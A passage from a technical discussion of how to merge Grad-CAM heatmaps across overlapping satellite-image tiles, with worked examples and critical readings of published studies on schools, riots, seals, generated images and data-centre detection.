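Weighting each tile by its probability is meant to keep rejected tiles out of the merged map, but whether it does depends on the divisor. Dividing by the sum of the probabilities gives 0.87, which is higher than the plain average because tiles A and B, where the pixel is bright, have almost all the weight. This is a reasonable summary of the accepted tiles. But if a pixel lies in a field where all four tiles have a probability of 0.05 and a scaled value of 1, the small weights cancel and the pixel gets a value of 1. Dividing by the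 number of tiles instead gives 0.05, so the field stays dark.

Tursun and colleagues use a rule close to this second version. For each patch, they scale the saliency map to the range 0 to 1 and multiply it by the network's confidence in the class. They then average the positive values at each pixel, ignoring zeros, and rescale the merged map. If the probabilities in the table are used as the confidence values, the example pixel gets 0.45 before the final rescaling.

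Their program has to ignore zeros because it places each map on an empty canvas the size of the image, and the empty part shouldn't count. But it also ignores zeros inside a tile, which mean that the network detected nothing in favour of the class. A spot that is bright in one tile and completely dark in three others therefore looks as bright as one that is equally bright in all four.

They can also skip patches with low confidence, which saves the time needed to compute their heatmaps. In one example this reduces 303 patches to 4. All the saliency methods they tested still improved significantly on the pointing game when the program discarded 99% of the patches, although the pictures get worse when it discards more than half. For the data-centre scene, a cut-off at a probability of 0.5 would remove C and D, and the scaled values would average 0.88. The cut-off also creates a new kind of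 seam, because a tile at 0.49 vanishes from the map while a tile at 0.51 counts in full.

### Adding up to a scene score

To say what a merged map explains, we need to know how the tile scores become a decision about the scene. Suppose that the scene score is the mean of the class scores of all $T$ tiles:

$$S_{\text{scene}} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_t S_t$$

On a network with average pooling and one linear layer, the signed raw map of each tile adds up to its class score minus the bias. The maps of all the tiles can therefore divide the scene score among the places in the scene:

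$$E(x) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t \ni x} R_t(x), \qquad \sum_x E(x) = S_{\text{scene}} - b$$

Here $R_t(x)$ is the value of the cell that contains pixel $x$, divided by 1,024, the number of pixels in the cell. Spreading the values over pixels is necessary because a stride of 112 pixels is 3.5 cells, so the cells of neighbouring tiles don't line up. A stride of 96 or 128 pixels would align them.

The formula divides by the total number of tiles, which is the same everywhere, rather than by the coverage count. For example, take two one-dimensional tiles of two cells each that overlap by one cell. The left tile has signed values 3 and 1, and the right tile has 2 and −1. Without the bias, the tile scores are 4 and 1, and the scene score is 2.5.

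| Rule | Left place | Middle place | Right place | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the signed maps and divide by the number of tiles | 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| Divide by the coverage count instead | 3 | 1.5 | −1 | 3.5 |
| Remove negative values first, then proceed as in the top row | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 3 |
| Remove negative values, scale each tile to a maximum of 1, then proceed as in the top row | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0 | 1.17 |

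Only the top row gives the scene score. The left and middle places contributed equally to that score, but dividing by the coverage count makes the left place twice as bright as the middle one, so it looks more important. Scaling each tile makes the middle place the brightest.

A map without the division has dim margins, which are correct for this scene score because equipment in the interior influences four tile scores, while equipment in a corner influences only one. The divided map shows how much a place contributes on average to a tile that contains it. It is better for comparing two cooling yards in different parts of a scene, but it is not a breakdown of the scene score.

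If the scene score is the mean of the tile probabilities, neither map divides it exactly. The signed raw maps add up to logits, and a logit can rise a lot while barely changing a probability already close to 1.

### Scenes flagged by a single tile

For a search over a large region, the mean tile score is a poor score for the scene, because one data centre hardly changes the average of 7,744 tiles. An analyst would rather flag a scene when its highest tile score exceeds a threshold. The flag then depends only on the highest-scoring tile, so only that tile's heatmap explains it.

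Taking the largest value at each pixel does not match this decision rule. If tile A has the highest score in the scene, its heatmap explains the flag and gives the example pixel a scaled value of 0.75. The maximum rule gives that pixel a value of 1, which comes from tiles B and C. Elsewhere in the scene, the largest value may come from another tile, so the merged map as a whole does not correspond to any score that the classifier computed. To match the decision rule, the program has to choose the tile with the highest score and show that tile's map unchanged.

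The explanation is still incomplete if several tiles exceed the threshold. With a probability threshold of 0.5, tile B would have flagged the scene even without tile A. An analyst who wants to know what it would take to remove the flag needs the heatmaps of all the tiles above the threshold, side by side.

Yang and colleagues' system diagnoses a biopsy from its highest-scoring patches, as a pathologist would diagnose cancer from a few cancerous sites, but its heatmap averages all patches. In an extreme case, a spot could be fully bright in the decisive patch and dark in the 80 others that contain it, and its value in the merged map would be about 0.01. Yang and colleagues used the maps mainly to show where the malignant tissue lies. Averaging many views is defensible for that purpose, but less suitable for showing why the system diagnosed cancer.

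### Differences in context

The average also hides a dependence on context. In the four-tile example, the same roof has a raw value of 6 or 4 when the cooling yard is in view and 0.4 or 0.2 when it is not. In a network with average pooling and one linear layer, the channel weights are the same for every tile, so the difference must come from the activations, which depend on the surroundings within the receptive field. This suggests that the network responds to the roof together with the yard. The merged value of 2.65 doesn't show this, because a piece of roof with a raw value of 2.65 in all four tiles would look the same.

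The program can keep this information by also computing the standard deviation of the values at each pixel. In the example it is about 2.5, nearly as large as the mean, and for the roof with four equal values it is zero. A high standard deviation is a reason to look at the separate heatmaps. Some of the variation comes from the grid, since a pixel at the centre of a cell in one tile can lie at the border between two cells in the next.

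Averaging doesn't cancel errors that all the tiles share. If the receptive fields of a ResNet-50 are offset from the cells by about 7 metres, as calculated in the previous section, every tile's heatmap has the same offset and so does the merged map. Merging can also make the map look finer than it is. When the cells of overlapping tiles are offset by half their width, the merged values change every 8 metres, but each still comes from cells 16 metres wide.

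### An objection from pathology

Pathologists face a similar problem with digital slides, which can measure more than 100,000 pixels on a side. *Resource-Frugal Classification and Analysis of Pathology Slides Using Image Entropy* (Frank, 2020) rejects overlapping tiles for Grad-CAM because each heatmap "contains unique information". Its classifier distinguishes two types of lung cancer and scores a slide by averaging its tile probabilities. The classifier uses only the tiles whose pixel values vary at least as much as those of the whole slide, about 41% of the total. Without overlap, the Grad-CAM maps therefore cover a minority of the slide in separate pieces, which a clinician would have to examine one by one.

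Frank doesn't elaborate on the phrase, but it fits two difficulties. Each heatmap explains the score of a different tile, so the four values at a pixel relate to four different scores. If each heatmap also has its own scale, their average has no clear meaning, as the example with the rejected tiles shows.

Neither difficulty rules out overlap. We can choose the scale, and raw values from the same network, layer and target are comparable. Heatmaps for different questions can also have a meaningful sum. If the scene is classified by the mean of its tile scores, the contributions to those scores are parts of one total, and adding them is exact for a network with pooling and a linear layer. Frank's slide score is also a mean, but of probabilities, so for his classifier the sum would be an approximation at best.

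The objection would also apply to his alternative, which averages the class probabilities of overlapping tiles at each pixel, because a tile's probability is just as specific to that tile as its heatmap is. Probabilities have the advantage of being on the same scale in every tile.

His argument is strongest when one tile determines the result or when context affects it, because the analyst then needs to see how the heatmaps differ.

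### Probability maps

The map that Frank proposes gives each pixel the mean probability of the tiles that contain it:

$$P(x) = \frac{1}{N(x)} \sum_{t \ni x} p_t$$

The pixel in the four-tile example gets 0.52. Averaging overlapping predictions is older than Grad-CAM. Selvaraju and colleagues mention earlier work by Oquab and colleagues, who classified many patches around a pixel and averaged their class scores. Averaging is also common in pathology. *Head and Neck Cancer Detection in Digitized Whole-Slide Histology* describes taking patches 101 pixels wide at a stride of 50 and averaging four predictions in the overlapping areas. *Computational Mapping of Reactive Stroma in Prostate Cancer Yields Interpretable, Prognostic Biomarkers* (2026) also averages overlapping predictions and keeps a map of the counts.

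A probability map has no problem with rejected tiles, since a tile with a probability of 0.05 contributes 0.05 everywhere. Its weakness is that it treats all places within a tile alike. Suppose that every tile containing a certain cooling tower has a probability of 1 and every other tile has a probability of 0. With tiles of width $W$ at every possible position, a pixel at a horizontal distance $d_x$ and a vertical distance $d_y$ from the tower has the value

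$$P = \left(1 - \frac{d_x}{W}\right)\left(1 - \frac{d_y}{W}\right)$$

as long as both distances are smaller than $W$. The map peaks at the tower, but it falls to half its maximum only 56 metres away to each side. The spot is therefore 112 metres wide at half its maximum, compared with 16 metres for a single bright Grad-CAM cell. A shorter stride makes the steps in the map smaller but doesn't make the spot narrower. *Partial Labeled Gastric Tumor Segmentation via patch-based Reiterative Learning* (2017) illustrates such maps at strides of 512, 256, 128 and 64 pixels, from no overlap to 64 patches per pixel.

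Frank used tiles 550 pixels wide with an overlap of 92% for one of his maps. A tile that contains both a tumour and a stain gets one probability, whichever of them the classifier responded to, so Frank goes too far when he writes that such maps let clinicians see whether a classification rests on the proper anatomy. The slide score is the mean of all the tiles that passed the selection, so misclassified tiles pull it towards the wrong diagnosis. Frank nevertheless leaves misclassified regions uncoloured because, he writes, they do not contribute to the classification. This hides the evidence against the class, much as Grad-CAM does when it removes negative values.

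A probability map shows the data-centre classifier's output for each tile. If tiles that show only bare roof have high probabilities, the classifier doesn't need to see cooling equipment. Unlike a conclusion drawn from a heatmap, this one doesn't depend on the choice of scale or layer.

Another way to draw the map is to assign each tile's probability only to the pixel at its centre. *Patchnet* (2017) does this with an interpretable classifier built from small patches. The paper reports that averaging over all patches that contain a pixel gave worse results, especially in smoothness.

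Grad-CAM heatmaps and probability maps can also be used together. *Targeted Chemical Monitoring and Integrated Preclinical Evaluation of Zishui Qinggan Yin*, a study of precancerous tissue in the oesophagus, uses probability maps for whole slides and Grad-CAM for selected fields at high magnification. In a satellite scene, a probability map could show which tiles to inspect, and the unmerged heatmaps could show which parts of each tile contributed to its score.

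### One pass over the whole scene

A network with average pooling accepts an image of any size, so a program could run it once on the whole scene and avoid merging. The last feature maps of a ResNet-50 would then have 313 by 313 cells, and class activation mapping would combine them into one map of the scene without seams or coverage counts. The main drawback is memory use, since the first layer alone produces 64 feature maps of 5,000 by 5,000 cells, which take up 6.4 gigabytes at 4 bytes per number.

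The network's class score for such a large image would be useless, because pooling would average a facility of 49 cells with almost 98,000 others. The map avoids this problem because each cell keeps its own value. Averaging these values over windows of 7 by 7 cells gives something like a tile score, but the number differs because cells near the border of a separate tile receive padding in place of the surrounding ground, whereas a cell in the full scene can draw on pixels up to 241 pixels away in every direction, including many outside the tile. The map from a single pass therefore explains a slightly different computation from the one that produced the tile scores. It becomes the right explanation if the analyst also bases the decisions on the single pass.

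*An annotation-free whole-slide training approach to pathological classification of lung cancer types* compares maps from two networks. The first network processed whole slides, and class activation mapping showed the important regions. The second classified tiles, and the researchers assembled its probabilities into a map. According to the study, the whole-slide map highlighted suspicious areas more completely, especially small lesions. But the networks were trained differently, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from avoiding tiles.

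### Tests of merging rules

Most published tests of merging rules concern predictions rather than explanations. Gatti, Mariani and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest comparison in *Large-Scale Avalanche Mapping from SAR Images with Deep Learning-based Change Detection*. Their network estimates the probability of an avalanche for every pixel of a satellite radar image. For a region of Norway they had not used in training, they merged predictions from patches that overlapped by half and counted an avalanche as found if the map covered at least half its area.

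| Merging rule | Precision | Recall | F1 score | Avalanches found, of 112 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap | 0.806 | 0.789 | 0.798 | 70 |
| Minimum | 0.834 | 0.771 | 0.801 | 68 |
| Maximum | 0.792 | 0.814 | 0.803 | 77 |
| Mean | 0.821 | 0.789 | 0.805 | 72 |
| Gaussian centre-weighting | 0.820 | 0.793 | 0.806 | 73 |
| Centre of each patch only | 0.817 | 0.795 | 0.806 | 73 |

Precision is the share of the marked area that is correct, recall is the share of the avalanche area that is marked, and the F1 score combines the two. The merging rules have almost equal F1 scores. Taking the maximum finds more avalanches but also gives more false alarms, and taking the minimum does the reverse. Tiles without overlap scored nearly as well but left visible seams. The threshold mattered more than the merging rule. When Gatti and colleagues chose a threshold that favoured recall, the maximum rule found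 90 avalanches instead of 77.

These results don't apply to heatmaps. Gatti and colleagues could compare each merged map with outlines of real avalanches, but no one can mark on an image the correct explanation of a classifier's scores. The probabilities they merged also share one scale, so rejected tiles don't cause the same difficulty.

Other studies of aerial and satellite images state their rule for merging predictions without comparing it with alternatives. *Mapping and Classification of Trees Outside Forests using Deep Learning* (2025) averages the probabilities from windows of 1,024 pixels at a stride of 128. Detectors that draw boxes need a different rule, so *Satellite Imagery Multiscale Rapid Detection with Windowed Networks* (2018) removes duplicate boxes from windows that overlap by 15%.

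For heatmaps, even the merging rule is often unclear. *Deep learning integrates histopathology and proteogenomics at a pan-cancer level* describes class activation maps of tiles that the researchers "aggregated back to intact slide size", a description that would fit several of the rules above. *Development of metastasis and survival prediction model*, a study of breast cancer, describes its slide heatmaps using both tile-level prediction scores and tile-level class activation maps, so a reader can't easily tell which the colours represent.

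Tursun and colleagues tested their merging method on explanations for 2,000 ImageNet photographs. In the deletion and insertion tests, using more image sizes and more densely spaced patches improved the maps. These tests measure how well a merged map explains a network's score for the whole photograph, but in a tiled satellite scene the network never scores the whole image. There appears to be no published test of merging rules for Grad-CAM in that setting.

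A simple program could run such a test. It would cover one small place in the scene, reclassify every tile that contains it, and recompute the scene score with the analyst's decision rule. Repeating this at many places would show which merged map best predicts the changes in score. The ranking of the maps would probably depend on the decision rule, since covering a cooling yard always changes a mean over tiles but changes a maximum only if the yard lies in the highest-scoring tile.

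## Heatmaps of satellite-scene classifiers in published studies

Researchers developed Grad-CAM on everyday photographs, which mostly show a few large, upright objects. Satellite tiles differ from these photographs in ways that affect both what a classifier learns and how well a person can judge its heatmaps by eye.

### Overhead images

A data hall can run from north to south in one satellite tile and diagonally across another, so researchers often flip and rotate tiles at random during training so that classifiers learn to recognise objects at any angle. Tingzon, Ozturk and Dotu (2024), in *Large-scale School Mapping using Weakly Supervised Deep Learning for Universal School Connectivity*, did this with classifiers that detect schools. Yerzhanuly (2025), in *Deepfake Geography*, trained classifiers to recognise AI-generated satellite images, but flipped the images only from left to right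 and rotated them by no more than 10 degrees. A classifier trained this way could still learn cues that depend on orientation, such as the direction of shadows. A single heatmap wouldn't reveal this, because it shows where the shadow is but not whether its direction matters. Researchers can easily check by rotating the tile 90 degrees, computing a second heatmap and rotating it back. If the classifier doesn't rely on orientation, the two heatmaps should nearly match.

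Tiles also contain many objects of very different sizes. In *From Prediction to Explanation*, Warnke and Runfola (2025) trained a classifier to predict riots. They give the example of a road that runs the length of an image and passes through several cells of a heatmap, while dozens of the vehicles on it may share a single cell.

A tile labelled "school" may also contain houses, shops and a football pitch. Anything that usually surrounds a school can become a spurious cue, and the choice of negative examples determines which cues are enough to separate the classes. Tingzon and colleagues criticise earlier school-mapping studies for taking their negative examples from forests, deserts and water, which made the classifiers look more accurate than they would be in a town. Such examples would also make the heatmaps misleading, because a network that only detects buildings can tell a village school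 from a desert, and its heatmap would still be bright on the school. The data-centre classifier would have the same problem if most of its "other" tiles showed fields.

Tingzon and colleagues took their negative examples from built-up areas instead. Some show hospitals, churches, hotels or office buildings, and the rest show random places where people live. They used two negative examples for every school.

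A review that Warnke and Runfola cite found that researchers most often explain satellite models for land cover, farming and natural hazards. The studies in the table cover more specific targets. Zhou and colleagues' seal detector, mentioned earlier for its LayerCAM results, draws boxes around objects in drone images, but it is useful here because the researchers tested it by altering the images.

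| Study | Images | Network explained | Heatmap method | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tingzon and colleagues | About 110,000 tiles from ten African countries | The best single network for each country, in some cases a vision transformer | Seven methods, including Grad-CAM | Replaced the brightest 10% of pixels |
| Warnke and Runfola | 32,548 city images from 24 countries | ResNet-18 | Score-CAM | Blacked out the brightest places and compared them with land-use maps |
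| Zhou and colleagues | Almost 2,000 drone images from Alaska | Object detector built on a ResNet-50 | HiResCAM and LayerCAM | Compared heatmaps with boxes and, separately, altered the seals |
| Yerzhanuly | More than 130,000 real and AI-generated images | ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | Looked at 20 examples |

### Locating schools

Tingzon and colleagues use heatmaps to locate schools rather than to check a model. Their work is part of Giga, a United Nations initiative to connect every school to the internet. Governments need to know where the schools are, but in Senegal about 20% of the locations are missing from the official data. Marking school buildings by hand across whole countries would be expensive, so the researchers trained classifiers on labels for whole tiles and took the locations from the heatmaps.

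Each tile covers 300 by 300 metres. The researchers trained nine networks for each country and combined the best of each of three types by averaging their probabilities. The combined classifiers scored between 0.966 and 0.998 on the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises performance across all thresholds and equals 1 for a perfect classifier.

1. Cut the country into tiles that overlap by half and skip those without buildings. For Senegal, this leaves about 500,000 tiles.
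2. Classify each tile, and compute a heatmap only if the probability of "school" exceeds a threshold. The thresholds lie between 0.32 and 0.40, depending on the country.
3. Convert the position of the brightest pixel into a geographical coordinate.
4. Draw a circle with a radius of 50 metres around each coordinate. Where circles overlap, keep only the coordinate with the highest probability.

This procedure avoids most of the problems of merged heatmaps because it doesn't compute heatmaps for rejected tiles and never averages heatmaps on different scales. But it can count a school twice if the brightest pixels in two neighbouring tiles are more than 100 metres apart, for example if one is on a classroom block and the other is on a sports field. For countries with larger schools, such as Botswana, Tingzon and colleagues enlarged the circles to 150 metres.

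The researchers compared the program's results for Senegal with the government's records. At a probability threshold of 0.5, the program marked 12,352 places, and the cleaned government data contained 9,033 schools. The researchers matched 6,983 of these schools to predictions, counting any pair within 250 metres as a match. This left 2,050 schools in the government data without a matching prediction, and 5,369 predictions that might be unmapped schools, false alarms or duplicates.

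These matches are good evidence about the classifier but almost none about the heatmaps. No point in a 300-metre tile is more than 212 metres from the tile's centre, so if a school lies in a tile that the classifier accepts, a program that ignored the heatmap and always marked the centre would also be close enough to count as a match. The government's coordinates are too imprecise for a much stricter test, because officials sometimes recorded them at a gate, on the nearest road or at the centre of an administrative area. A better test would be to mark the school buildings in a few hundred tiles and measure whether the brightest pixel is closer to them than the centre is. These tiles should come from the overlapping grid, because the test tiles are centred on known schools and would unfairly favour the centre.

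Tingzon and colleagues tested how much the highlighted areas affect the networks' predictions. They replaced the 10% of pixels that were brightest in the heatmap with weighted averages of their neighbours, which leaves a smooth patch instead of a hole, and measured how far the network's confidence dropped.

| Method | Benin | Malawi | Senegal | Zimbabwe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.532 | 0.210 | 2.061 | 2.025 |
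| Grad-CAM++ | 0.175 | 0.581 | 1.776 | 2.083 |
| HiResCAM | 0.161 | 1.128 | 1.958 | 1.942 |
| GradCAMElementWise | 1.263 | 1.354 | 1.678 | 1.826 |

The choice of method mattered far more here than in the solar-panel comparison. In Malawi, the drop for GradCAMElementWise was more than six times as large as the drop for Grad-CAM. GradCAMElementWise is a variant that multiplies gradients and activations cell by cell, and it did best in six of the ten countries. Grad-CAM did best in three, and the study used the same large vision transformer for all three. The researchers computed the heatmaps at a layer before the network's final block, where averaging the gradients can lose information.

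The size of the drops is hard to interpret. Many exceed 1, so they can't be differences in probability, and the paper doesn't state the unit. It also doesn't report what happens when a program replaces a random 10% of the pixels, so we can't tell whether a drop of 0.5 is large or small. A useless heatmap can also score well, because when a method failed to produce a meaningful map, the program sometimes altered the entire image and confidence fell sharply. Tingzon and colleagues used an edge detector to find these cases and set their drop to zero.

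### Blacking out the highlighted places

Most people can recognise a school from above, but nobody knows in advance what a place looks like when a riot is about to happen, so we can't judge the heatmaps of Warnke and Runfola's classifier by whether they look sensible.

Warnke and Runfola's ResNet-18 receives an image of one square kilometre of a city, taken 24 to 48 hours before a riot or protest, at a resolution of 3 to 4 metres per pixel. For each of the 16,274 events, they also cut out a random urban square from the rest of the same satellite image as a negative example, which keeps the season, weather and camera the same for both classes. However, protests often take place in city centres, and the negative squares can come from any area with more than 300 inhabitants per square kilometre, so the classifier may partly distinguish centres from suburbs.

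To test the heatmaps, the researchers blacked out every pixel with a scaled value of at least 0.8 and ran the classifier again. On average this removed 1.6% of the image, an area equal to a square about 126 metres wide.

| | Original images | Highlighted places blacked out |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 89.4% | 68.5% |
| Riot images classified correctly, of 3,245 | 2,903 | 1,607 |
| Other images classified correctly, of 3,245 | 2,900 | 2,841 |

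A large effect from such a small area suggests that Score-CAM often found places that mattered. But Warnke and Runfola don't report blacking out a random 1.6% of each image for comparison. Predictions for the other images stayed stable, so black patches don't push predictions towards "riot" in general, but they might push them towards "no riot". Warnke and Runfola suggest instead that the asymmetry arises because the network treats an image as "no riot" by default and switches to "riot" when it detects particular features. Both explanations fit the table, and blacking out random areas could show which is right.

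For single riot images, the classifier's confidence mostly either collapsed or didn't change, with a collapse in about half of the images it had recognised correctly. Warnke and Runfola conclude that Score-CAM finds the relevant features in some images but not consistently. However, the proportion of one half doesn't estimate how often Score-CAM succeeds, because it results from how they chose the threshold. They tried thresholds in steps of 0.05 and settled on 0.8 because at that threshold the classifier recognised about half of all riot images. A lower threshold would have covered more of each image and probably changed more predictions.

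An unchanged prediction also doesn't prove the heatmap was wrong. Warnke and Runfola mention that the relevant features may extend beyond the blacked-out area or depend on their surroundings. The image may contain the same evidence twice, as in the first section's tile with two clusters of cooling towers.

The high threshold may also explain why the heatmap for an image with several road intersections seemed to mark only one. Warnke and Runfola wonder why the method ignored the others, but their picture shows only values of at least 0.8. An intersection at 70% of the maximum would be missing from it, even though it contributed almost as much to the heatmap as the visible one.

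The effect also varied between countries. Accuracy fell by 30 percentage points in the United Kingdom and by 12 in Iran. Some of the variation is probably chance, because the British result comes from only about 110 test images. Two examples show how little an analyst can learn by looking at the highlighted places. In an image of London and an image of Moscow, these places looked alike and had similar land use, but blacking them out changed the prediction only for London.

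### Removing seals

The effect of removing part of an image also depends on what replaces it. Zhou and colleagues altered the seals in 76 test images in three ways and measured the drop in the detector's confidence, which ranges from 0 to 1.

| Alteration | Average fall in confidence | Detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Fill with a constant background colour | 0.97 | 97.3% |
| Replace with random noise | 0.87 | 80.0% |
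| Blur | 0.27 | 21.3% |

An analyst who had tried only blurring might have concluded that the seals hardly mattered. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the detector relies on intact outlines and coherent patterns, but most of the evidence also fits a simpler explanation, that the detector may respond to dark shapes of about the right size on pale ice. A blurred seal is still such a shape, and the detector's false alarms included patches of black ice and other dark shapes. The researchers also tried filling parts of the seal with black. Their appendix gives a 100% success rate, but only 40 of the 76 images produced a successful result, so the rate appears to cover just those 40. If the detector still found seals in the other 36, a dark silhouette was sometimes enough for it to detect a seal.

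Zhou and colleagues used a search procedure, not the heatmaps, to choose what to alter. It divided the area in and around the seal's box into small pieces and repeatedly altered the piece that lowered confidence the most. The test shows that the detector needs the seal's own pixels, but it doesn't show that HiResCAM or LayerCAM found the most important ones. The researchers evaluated the heatmaps only by measuring how much of the highlight fell inside the boxes, which was 68% for LayerCAM and 59% for HiResCAM. Warnke and Runfola's test is more informative about the heatmaps because they used them to choose which places to black out.

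The heatmaps were also bright on the black ice that the detector mistook for seals. This confirms that the ice caused the false alarm, although the detector's box had already marked it. A heatmap would add more for a tile classifier, which draws no boxes. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding images of black ice to the training data. They had removed photographs without seals before training, which may have left the detector with too few examples of empty ice.

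### Comparing highlights with land use

Even if a highlighted place matters, we can't tell from its position what the classifier responds to. Warnke and Runfola tried to identify the features by overlaying land-use maps on their heatmaps. The maps have seven categories, including roads, open space, housing projects and informal settlements, and cover 5,541 of the 6,490 test images.

For each image, they calculated the share of each category in the whole image, $O_i$, and in the highlighted places, $R_i$. One of their measures of the difference is

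$$d = \sum_{i=1}^{7} \left| O_i - R_i \right|$$

The average of $d$ was 0.70. Warnke and Runfola report that the highlighted places did not differ significantly from the whole images, and conclude that the network learned patterns that land-use categories don't capture.

The statistical test can't support this conclusion. Warnke and Runfola assumed that $d$ can be as large as 7 and counted the shares as similar if the average was below 3.5. But each set of shares adds up to 1, so $d$ can never exceed 2, and the test would have counted the shares as similar whatever the heatmaps highlighted. Half of $d$ is the share of the highlighted area that would have to change category to match the whole image, so an average of 0.70 means that about 35% of the highlighted area would have to change, which is a considerable difference.

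This doesn't prove that the classifier responds to land use either. The highlighted area is so small that it would often contain only one or two categories, and a random patch of the same size would also differ from the whole image, so the highlighted places should be compared with random patches instead. If they contained roads much more often than the random patches did, roads or something beside them would be a plausible cue. An analyst could likewise use building outlines to check whether the data-centre classifier's highlights fall on roofs more often than chance would predict.

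Warnke and Runfola also tried to predict riots from the land-use shares alone, but a linear model explained only 10% of the variation. The shares are therefore a poor substitute for the classifier, at least in a simple model, though the classifier could still use land use together with other information. The land-use maps also contain errors, with their producers reporting 71% accuracy for the six categories other than roads.

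### Classes without an object

Yerzhanuly's classifiers are meant to detect AI-generated satellite images, so their heatmaps have no object to outline. Signs that an image was generated can include a lake with an unnatural edge, the same patch of forest in several places, or faint regularities spread over the whole image.

The ResNet-50 classified 87.0% of the test images correctly, and a vision transformer reached 95.1%. Yerzhanuly trained only a new final layer for the ResNet, leaving all its convolutional layers unchanged from their earlier training on everyday photographs. The network still ends in pooling and one linear layer, so averaging the gradients over each of its last feature maps loses no information.

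Yerzhanuly examined Grad-CAM heatmaps for ten images the ResNet classified correctly and ten it misclassified. In the correct cases, the highlights lay on areas such as lake edges, building edges and patterned vegetation. In the incorrect cases, they were often diffuse or lay on areas that seemed irrelevant. For the vision transformer, Yerzhanuly examined eight maps made by following attention weights through the network. These maps highlighted larger areas, including storage tanks and pipelines across an artificial industrial site. Yerzhanuly concludes that the ResNet relies on local texture and the transformer on the overall layout.

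This may be true, but the heatmaps are weak evidence for it. The two networks' maps were made with different explanation methods, and that difference alone could have made one set more concentrated. Neither kind of map can show that a network compares distant places. Two identical patches of forest may both be bright because the network detected the match, or because each has an odd texture of its own. Replacing one patch with a different piece of forest and measuring the score again would help distinguish these explanations.

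Scaling can make the problem worse, as it did for the tile filled with pale roof. Even if a faint regular pattern raises the score by a similar amount everywhere, the scaled heatmap may show bright spots, and an observer who expects a flaw may see one there.

The ResNet's mistakes provide some evidence that doesn't depend on the heatmaps. It often labelled real images of deserts and cloudy oceans as fake, as we would expect from a classifier that relies on texture.

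### A data-centre classifier

In 2025, Joshua Clymer published a real counterpart to the imaginary data-centre classifier. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes its results. The paper examines how countries could verify an agreement to limit AI development, which would require finding large groups of undeclared AI chips.

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the classifier found every facility in its sample with a power capacity above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. It missed all four smaller facilities, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

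The sample is too small to show the exact size at which the classifier begins to fail. The four facilities it missed were the only ones below 10 megawatts, and none was between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the classifier might work well at 5 megawatts or fail at 9. A classifier that finds half of all small facilities would still miss all four about 6% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the result comes from a single analysis and does not establish the smallest facility that satellites can reveal.

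They consider cooling equipment the main feature distinguishing data centres from other buildings. A 10-megawatt facility usually has a tall array of cooling towers on the ground or a large water-cooled chiller plant, which are economical only above 5 to 10 megawatts. A 1-megawatt facility typically uses air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A 0.1-megawatt facility fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units. A classifier that recognises large cooling equipment should therefore find large facilities but miss small ones.

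A classifier that recognises large buildings should do the same, because facilities with more power generally need more space.

| Facility | If the classifier responds to cooling equipment | If it responds to building size | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10 megawatts | Finds it by its cooling towers or large chiller plant | Finds it by its large hall | Found |
| 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts | Misses it because the equipment looks ordinary | Misses it because the building is small or mainly serves another purpose | Missed |

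Both explanations predict the same results because capacity, cooling equipment and building size tend to rise together. Size and cooling equipment are also linked in commercial buildings more generally. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a survey in which 43% of US commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres had a cooling tower, against 3% of smaller ones. Unless someone chooses the training images to break this link, a network can use either cooling equipment or building size and be right most of the time.

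Building size might help to separate the explanations. Koopmanschap and Barten, citing Clymer, estimate that a 10-megawatt facility needs roughly 2,000 square metres. Many supermarkets are at least that large, and a cooling-tower array beside such a small building would be unusual. If the classifier found facilities this small, size alone would be an unlikely explanation. But data centres often have much larger halls, and the reported results give the capacities of the facilities the classifier missed but not the footprints of those it found.

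The selection of training examples could also explain the misses. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI finds data centres for its directory through news, satellite imagery and earlier research. Koopmanschap and Barten note that this effort concentrated on facilities large and visible enough to verify from public sources. A classifier trained on such a list would have few examples of small data centres to learn from and might miss them even if they had a recognisable appearance.

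False alarms would tell us more about what the classifier responds to than the four misses do. A classifier that responds to size should mistake many warehouses for data centres, while one that responds to cooling equipment should more often mistake hospitals and factories that have cooling towers. Koopmanschap and Barten report only how many data centres the classifier found and missed, and a classifier that labelled every large building a data centre would have produced the same figures.

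## Tests of whether a heatmap reflects the model

In the satellite studies above, researchers checked heatmaps by eye, by altering images or by comparing the highlights with land-use maps. Researchers who study explanation methods have developed standard tests, in which they randomise the network, remove the highlighted pixels or compare the heatmap with marks that people have drawn.

### Randomising the network

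An edge detector outlines the roofs and roads in a satellite tile without using a classifier, and its output can look much like a heatmap. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) therefore proposes that, at a minimum, a heatmap that explains a trained network should change when the network loses what it has learned.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested in two ways whether heatmaps depend on the model. The first test replaced the network's weights with random numbers, starting at the layer that produces the class scores and working down towards the image. For Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet photographs, the paper did this in 17 stages and computed new heatmaps after each one. In a variant of this test, it randomised one layer at a time and left the others as they were.

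For the second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of the images. It could only do this by memorising the labels, and on new images it was no better than guessing. They then compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels. This test used small networks and simple pictures of handwritten digits and clothes.

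Adebayo and colleagues used several measures of similarity between heatmaps. One was the rank correlation, which they calculated both with the signs of the values and without them. Another compared the directions of edges in the two maps. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches at the same position in maps $A$ and $B$:

$$\text{SSIM} = L \cdot S, \qquad L = \frac{c_1 + 2\, m_A m_B}{c_1 + m_A^2 + m_B^2}, \qquad S = \frac{c_2 + 2\, v_{AB}}{c_2 + v_A + v_B}$$

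Here $m$ is the mean of a patch, $v$ is its variance, $v_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two patches, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants.

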